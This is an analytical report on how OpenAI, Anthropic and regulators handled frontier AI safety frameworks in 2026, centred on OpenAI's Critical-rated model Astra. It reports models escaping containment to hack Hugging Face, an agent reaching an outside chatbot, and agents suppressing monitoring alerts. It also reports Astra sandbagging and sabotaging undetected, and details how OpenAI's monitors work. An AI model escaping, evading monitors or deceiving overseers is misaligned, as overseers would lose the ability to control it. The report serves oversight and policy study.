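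Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it might pause even where the policy did not require it, and in November it did. This counts against the fear that it would never slow down after dropping its promise to pause. It also weakens the February argument for dropping the promise, because Anthropic evidently thought it could tolerate holding back some models while its competitors continued. A voluntary pause is still weaker than the earlier promise, since Anthropic alone decides how long it lasts. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, and that version sets no conditions for ending such a pause.

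## OpenAI, July to September 2026: the first model rated Critical

OpenAI wrote its strictest rules for models that reach the Critical threshold, but for more than a year it had no such model. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, and critics argued that the model was already Critical. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra. It rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and released it on 3 September. OpenAI paused a lot of work that summer but continued some development of Astra, even though version 2 of its Preparedness Framework called for development to halt until the company had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs.

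### The rules for a Critical model

In version 2, OpenAI distinguishes the two thresholds by the kind of danger. A High model significantly worsens existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model can be Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. It must be able to do this for flaws of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
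- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

This definition comes with an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI had specified none in April 2025. An appendix gives several pages of example safeguards for High models, from refusal training to round-the-clock security staff, but has no equivalent for Critical ones. This omission was reasonable then, since nobody knew what a Critical model would be like. The halt requirement gave OpenAI a strong reason to write the standards before it needed them.

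OpenAI also indicated that those standards would appear in a later version of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it had no Critical models, and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This was an expectation rather than a promise, so failing to update the framework first would not by itself be a breach. But a reader in 2025 could fairly assume that OpenAI would publish new text before any model became Critical.

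Another rule takes effect earlier and requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, whether or not the company plans to release them. The instruction to halt, however, appears only beside the Critical threshold itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI had no plans to release that model.

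OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the research model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported.

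On 25 July, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought OpenAI had passed its own limit. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the model very much appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that and whether it would have Critical safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the model was Critical on a plain reading of the framework, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways to get in and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

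OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Johnston himself saw a possible gap in the argument. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. This is a good objection under the first definition, but the second has no such condition. Under the second, the dispute would be over whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened and whether the method of attack was new.

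OpenAI's later announcements imply that it had not designated the research model Critical. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and on 1 September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. OpenAI gave no reason in either announcement for not designating the research model Critical. The framework did not clearly require one, because OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments" and never planned to deploy the research model.

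If the critics were right, the halt was required in July. OpenAI did stop a good deal of work that month, but it presented this as a response to a security failure.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI starts handling the break-in as a security incident |
| 25 July | Fortune publishes the claim that the research model was Critical |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
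| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will rewrite the Preparedness Framework |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on the July incident |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Astra was not involved in the July incident, but OpenAI was already tightening its research systems when Astra's test results arrived, so many of the controls it applied to Astra in August had begun as fixes for that incident.

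*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team weeks before first rating a model Critical.

### The evidence for the rating

In its September announcement, OpenAI described three kinds of test.

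The first was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination: Astra's training data might have included material about these flaws, which could have let it reproduce solutions it had already seen without being able to solve new problems. The perfect score also could not show how far Astra's ability went beyond the test.

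OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran code of its own choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated much less text to do so. With only 20 flaws, each one counts for 5 percentage points, so the set is better for confirming a large gap than for measuring it precisely.

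In both versions of this test, OpenAI gave the model known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold is about finding unknown ones. During the second, Astra also discovered two zero-day flaws and used them in an attack. This was the test's most telling result, though it was accidental. OpenAI was reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers.

The third kind of evidence came from expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into a complete attack that could run commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control. This is close to the kind of severe flaw that Johnston thought might be missing from the July incident.

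These results are impressive but do not fully match the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI named one browser engine and described one browser and one operating system. It also did not explain how much the experts helped. OpenAI summarised the threshold by writing that Astra could work without a person "guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than the threshold's "without human intervention". It did not specify which of the two definitions Astra met. It may have had more evidence than it published.

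An executive who wanted to avoid the rating could have used any of these gaps to argue that Astra was only High. OpenAI did not, which is some evidence that it made the finding in good faith. However, the rating was less of a setback for OpenAI by then. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, and on the day it announced the rating, it also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

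### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September announcement describe several overlapping pauses. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model is trained by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results.

| Work that OpenAI paused | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case, as OpenAI secured each task |
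| RL training of the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | 7 August | As each piece of work met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

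OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the July incident, so the pause is weak evidence of how the company applied the Critical rules to Astra, even though it affected some of Astra's training. The finding of 7 August led to a narrower pause, which covered only the Astra work that fell short of OpenAI's new security requirements. By 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra tasks were still paused, while others met the requirements and continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

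Under the new controls, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any code that a model wrote, and tried to arrange its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It encrypted saved copies of Astra. From 7 August, it monitored Astra whenever it was used with tools. Before then, it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous.

The monitoring system uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they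 can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that was monitoring only for show would be unlikely to commit that much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that an Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and that only a limited group could then use it for an initial period.

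### Did the August controls satisfy the halt clause?

Suppose OpenAI had 100 Astra tasks running on 7 August, and 40 of them already met the new controls. Under its announced policy, those 40 could continue while the other 60 waited. If the halt clause applied, all 100 had to stop until OpenAI had finished specifying a Critical standard, including any that later turned out to meet it.

In OpenAI's defence, the clause requires the company to have "specified" a standard, but not to publish anything. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI stated plainly when it had to tell the public something. For example, it must "publicly acknowledge" any relaxation of its safeguards in response to a competitor's weaker ones. By 7 August it had requirements strict enough to separate acceptable Astra work from unacceptable work, which suggests that it had a standard to measure against. Once it had specified that standard,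 it no longer had to halt, and the rule on safeguards during development applied instead. Pausing the work that fell short is a sensible way to follow that rule.

OpenAI could also argue that the clause did not apply until 1 September, because until then OpenAI had only failed to rule Critical out. Version 2 has no general rule that doubt counts as reaching a threshold, and it requires safeguards but not a halt for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. The controls were in place by the time OpenAI reached a firm finding.

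A complete halt would also have prevented staff from testing safeguards on Astra, since those tests require running the model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, and a complete halt might have stopped that work too.

The case for a full halt is that OpenAI was still developing its standard while some work on Astra continued. On 7 August, less than a day after reaching its conclusion, the company wrote that it was "implementing" stricter controls. On 18 August, it wrote that since the July incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. It had held back the large training run while it "established higher bars" for safety and security. The clause also calls for a standard covering both safeguards and security controls, and neither August announcement sets out a Critical counterpart to the appendix for High models.

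The expected update supports this stricter reading. If OpenAI planned to revise the framework before any model became Critical, the revised framework was the natural place for the missing standard. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. The framework's annual review was also due by April 2026, although OpenAI could have done it without changing the text.

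A company that writes its standard while training continues will be tempted to require only what it can deliver without much delay. Halting training first removes some of that temptation, because the schedule has already slipped. But if the company can lift the halt by writing down its current plans, the halt may last no time at all. A well-prepared company should be able to avoid a halt, since the clause rewards it for having the standard ready, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have had one ready.

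OpenAI's earlier conduct weakens its argument about timing. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, though it read its rule on autonomy much more leniently. If doubt was enough for a High rating, it should be enough for a Critical one, where a mistake would be worse. OpenAI responded to its doubt about Astra by imposing stricter controls at once, but it did not apply the one consequence that the framework attaches specifically to the Critical threshold.

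OpenAI's reading fits the wording of the clause better, while the stricter reading fits the clause's purpose and the expected update. By 28 August, OpenAI had probably done enough to satisfy the clause, if its internal requirements were as complete as it suggested. Its compliance in the three weeks before that is more doubtful. A dated document setting out the Critical standard would settle the matter, and OpenAI could have published one without the details that would help an attacker. Without that document, this is a disputed interpretation, not a proven breach. The missed update is easier to judge, because OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before a model reached Critical but rated Astra under the old one.

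The order of events also favoured the company. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. If it had made the declaration first, it would have had to explain publicly why it was expanding development of a model family that its framework required it to stop developing. The order may simply reflect when OpenAI finished its tests. It gave no date for its final decision on the rating.

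### Releasing a Critical model

Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model as long as the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met this standard. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

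For ordinary users, the first protection is the model's own training. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Separate classifiers may catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse, but attackers can keep trying and need only one attempt to succeed.

OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user, so it built a test based on the July incident, using very hard tasks and "honeypots" (tempting but forbidden targets). Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions.

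Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider evidence that Astra can recognise when it is being tested. A score of zero is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves outside tests if it may have recognised the test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which matters because monitoring is supposed to catch what alignment training misses. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that it had asked the model to hide in most of these cases, and that Astra otherwise breaks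 safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Hidden underperformance is also a problem for the thresholds, because a developer can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model performs as well as it can on the test. Under Version 2, OpenAI must either use a test method that defeats deliberate underperformance or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's ability. This rule did not matter much for Astra in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had already given it the top rating, but it could matter a great deal for Astra's successors in biology and AI self-improvement, where the company may still want to show that a model is below Critical.

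OpenAI published these weaknesses on the day of release, so outsiders could question the decision. But they had no published Critical standard to compare the safeguards with, so they could not check whether "sufficiently" meant more for Astra than it had for a High model.

### Another escape, and a shelved model

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an agent in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the task about two and a half hours after that.

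The monitoring worked better than in July, when OpenAI was not watching the model at all. But in September one misconfigured service allowed limited internet access, although OpenAI had designed its network controls in August to block access even if one service was compromised. The response also took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for serious alerts, if this counted as one.

After a minor escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. By OpenAI's account, this stop was broader than the one on 7 August, which was prompted by a possible Critical rating and allowed Astra work that met the new controls to continue.

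During that stoppage, on 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

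Shelving a planned release is strong evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a product, but it is less clear that the Preparedness Framework was the reason. The thresholds in version 2 are based on a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported problem was how it tended to behave. Behaviour still matters under the framework because OpenAI can cite good alignment as evidence that a dangerous model is safe enough, so a Critical model that deceives its users might fail on that ground. But version 2 sets no minimum standard for alignment, so the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed must come from somewhere else or from a judgement about what "sufficiently" requires.

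### What the rewrite has produced

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company presented the changes as part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

The rewrite addresses a weakness in version 2, which is mostly about the decision to release a model. The July and September escapes both happened before any release. OpenAI believes the protections already on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The research model was more dangerous partly because it ran without those protections.

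Three publications have followed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably. The company offered some early guidelines and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Such a rule would have covered the gap in August, because developers would have had to justify continuing each run whether or not the model had reached a threshold.

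On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

The fullest account came two days later in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the statement, the main protections change at each stage:

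| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

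OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection. It has also built a central control that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Engineers are trying to remove the delay, which comes from how the system stores permissions. The control is a useful safeguard, but the September escape suggests that deciding to give the instruction takes longer than carrying it out.

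The statement improves on version 2 by covering the period before release in detail and giving figures that outsiders could later check against incident reports. It also commits OpenAI to investigate any safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, an option that version 2 does not include.

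But a description of current practice is easier to change than a framework. Version 2 at least required a halt after a specific finding. The November statement starts from where a model is running. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model when the evidence falls short, but the company decides how much evidence is enough. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, much as before. If staff disagree about whether to make an incident public, the advisory group decides, and OpenAI's leadership still chooses its members. Twelve days after the statement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond their own company's rules and proposed limits for every leading lab.

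## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

In August 2025, when xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own honesty limit, no US law required xAI to follow its safety framework. California passed such a law the next month, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. European regulators gained enforcement powers over the most advanced models in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies still write their own thresholds under all three sets of rules.

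### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before and then convened experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have these main duties:

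| Duty | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write, publish, implement and comply with one | Review it at least once a year |
| Changes | Publish any materially modified framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part; a system card can serve as the report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
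| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the same office | Within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models internally. The law itself sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could probably comply by describing that approach, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

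SB 53's rule on transparency reports is firmer. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google could not lawfully have waited until 22 days after release to publish the model's first model card. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to get others' help developing or evaluating them. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release qualified, but that would have been hard to defend for a model in a free app open to everyone.

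The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. An honest mistake about whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore unlikely to break the law if the developer followed its own procedure and had reasonable grounds.

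SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its own framework. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who complained monthly updates, and show complaints to its officers and directors each quarter, except for any officer or director the complaint accuses.

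Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The bill's final amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a September 2025 analysis published by the California Legislature. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The final law requires no audits, though an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks. Those audits would have started in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

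### Changes and incidents that the law can miss

The 30-day rule lets a company change its framework before publishing the change. Suppose a framework requires a certain safeguard. The company deletes the requirement on 1 March, releases a model without the safeguard on 2 March, and publishes the new text with its reasons on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but the public learned of the change four weeks after the release. The company would still need to word its 2 March transparency report carefully, because saying it had followed its framework could mislead readers who knew only the old text.

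The rule applies only to "material" modifications, a term that SB 53 does not define. In May 2025, Anthropic called its new footnote on insiders a minor revision, but Ryan Greenblatt doubted that it was minor. Under SB 53, the company would first decide whether such a change was material, and the attorney general could challenge that decision. The rule may not apply if a company reinterprets its framework without editing the text. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI explained its reading of the autonomy clause in a system card and left the framework unchanged.

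The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke this

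OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. The exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. But getting past a network control isn't necessarily deceptive. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake.

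A later discovery fits the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this deceptively and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI told the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

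### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the safety duties. A company can choose not to follow the code, but must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework meant to ensure that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This goes further than SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company still defines acceptable risk in its framework, but a regulator can question that definition.

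Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain how the company identified and analysed the systemic risks and what it did to reduce them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. In describing its own duties, OpenAI says it updates a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, but can skip one if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model will come out within a month. It must also assess its framework every 12 months and write a plan to fix any failure to follow it.

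The code requires independent outside evaluators, while SB 53 and the frameworks of the three leading developers generally do not. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt from this requirement if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

Both exceptions are reasonable but open to dispute. Companies release new versions every few weeks, and having outsiders evaluate each one would use up the time of a small number of experts. But companies judge similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, and a small overall gain can hide a large one in a dangerous area. OpenAI made a comparable judgement when it used its ordinary models' results as proxies for the Pro versions, and outsiders could not check that either. The second exception matters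 most for risks such as nuclear weapons, where few people outside government know enough to evaluate a model.

Signatories must report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. A break-in like July's fits these categories more easily than California's because they don't require a death or injury. But the code applies to models for the EU market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the activity.

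The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission may begin with requests for information, which outsiders might not hear about.

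### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

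From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, and frontier developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one.

The most important difference between the New York and California laws is who will be in charge. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers. For instance, it can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it cannot tell companies what a threshold should look like. If New York's office reads its powers broadly, it could require developers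 to state their thresholds precisely enough for someone else to check them. It has not yet proposed rules, so it is unclear whether it will do this.

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that makes companies keep their promises can encourage them to promise less. Suppose one company commits not to release any model that answers more than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and another commits to "appropriate safeguards". The first company releases a model that answers 6%, and the second releases one that answers 30%. California could easily prove that the first company broke its framework. Although the second company's model is much more dangerous, the state would have to persuade a court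 that its safeguards were not appropriate.

xAI's framework changed in this direction. Six months after SB 53 took effect, the company replaced its two numeric limits with an overall judgement, which is harder to break. xAI may have had other reasons, but the law gave it no reason to keep the numbers. It had only to publish the new version with a justification, and SB 53 has no test of whether a justification is good enough.

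*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers the fullest defence of this approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but that waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. California's SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions. It also makes them disclose evidence that the government can check and lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says the state still needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

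That is a good argument against writing numeric thresholds into a statute in 2025. Legislators would have had trouble choosing numbers that still made sense a year later, when models passed most of the quick biology tests. It is less convincing as a description of what California can verify, because the state receives summaries and incident reports that companies write themselves and nobody has to audit. Employees may be the best check, because they can see when a published account differs from what the company did.

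Even so, a weak promise with legal force has some advantages over a strong one without it. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, which xAI lacked when it launched Grok 4. A company can still abandon a commitment, but it must publicly explain any material change, whereas OpenAI left several of its 2025 changes out of its change log. A company also takes a legal risk if it falsely claims to be keeping a promise it has published.

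### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote a separate document for the new laws, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026. This is its official framework in California and the public summary of its framework for the EU. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
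|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
| Models covered | Releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, whatever computing power went into them | Models that meet the legal definitions |
| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity, weapons including nuclear and radiological ones, manipulation, loss of control |
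| Model at the top cybersecurity level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No release unless safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Who handles changes | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides; the board can reverse the decision | The advisory group or senior executives propose; the legal department oversees the process; material changes go to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board "for oversight" |
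| Public notice of changes | No deadline | A change log with reasons within 30 days of a material change |

The legal document covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters, and OpenAI has to explain changes to it, but it contains fewer specific commitments. OpenAI defines the top cybersecurity tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, yet leaves out the instruction to halt development. OpenAI mentions approving further development where the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not promise to stop when the risk is too high. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. It presents this as an example of past caution, so it may not be bound to do the same next time.

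This matters for the dispute over Astra. The halt clause that OpenAI may have broken in August 2026 is in its Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 requires the company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated a different document as that framework.

OpenAI's designation of one document as its legal framework may not settle whether its voluntary Preparedness Framework is also binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Preparedness Framework quite well. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases. A prosecutor could argue that both are binding. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one published framework and that it has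 clearly identified which one. I think OpenAI has the stronger argument, since otherwise any safety document a developer published might become binding.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies whichever document contains the promise to halt. OpenAI could break the law if it falsely announced that it had halted work on a Critical model. But if it promised in good faith to halt and later decided not to, the original promise would not have been a false statement.

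One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company that faces a fine for every broken promise may stop making ambitious ones, while a separate voluntary document lets it aim higher without that risk. This partly answers thezvi's worry that enforcement would punish companies for good commitments. The drawback is that the strongest commitments become the hardest to enforce, and readers may assume that the law protects them.

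Anthropic had done this before OpenAI. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 before the law took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The law therefore did not clearly prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026. xAI instead revised its existing framework to comply with the law.

### Enforcement so far

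California has announced no penalty or official finding under SB 53, including on the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Hugging Face incident brought a much stronger response. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

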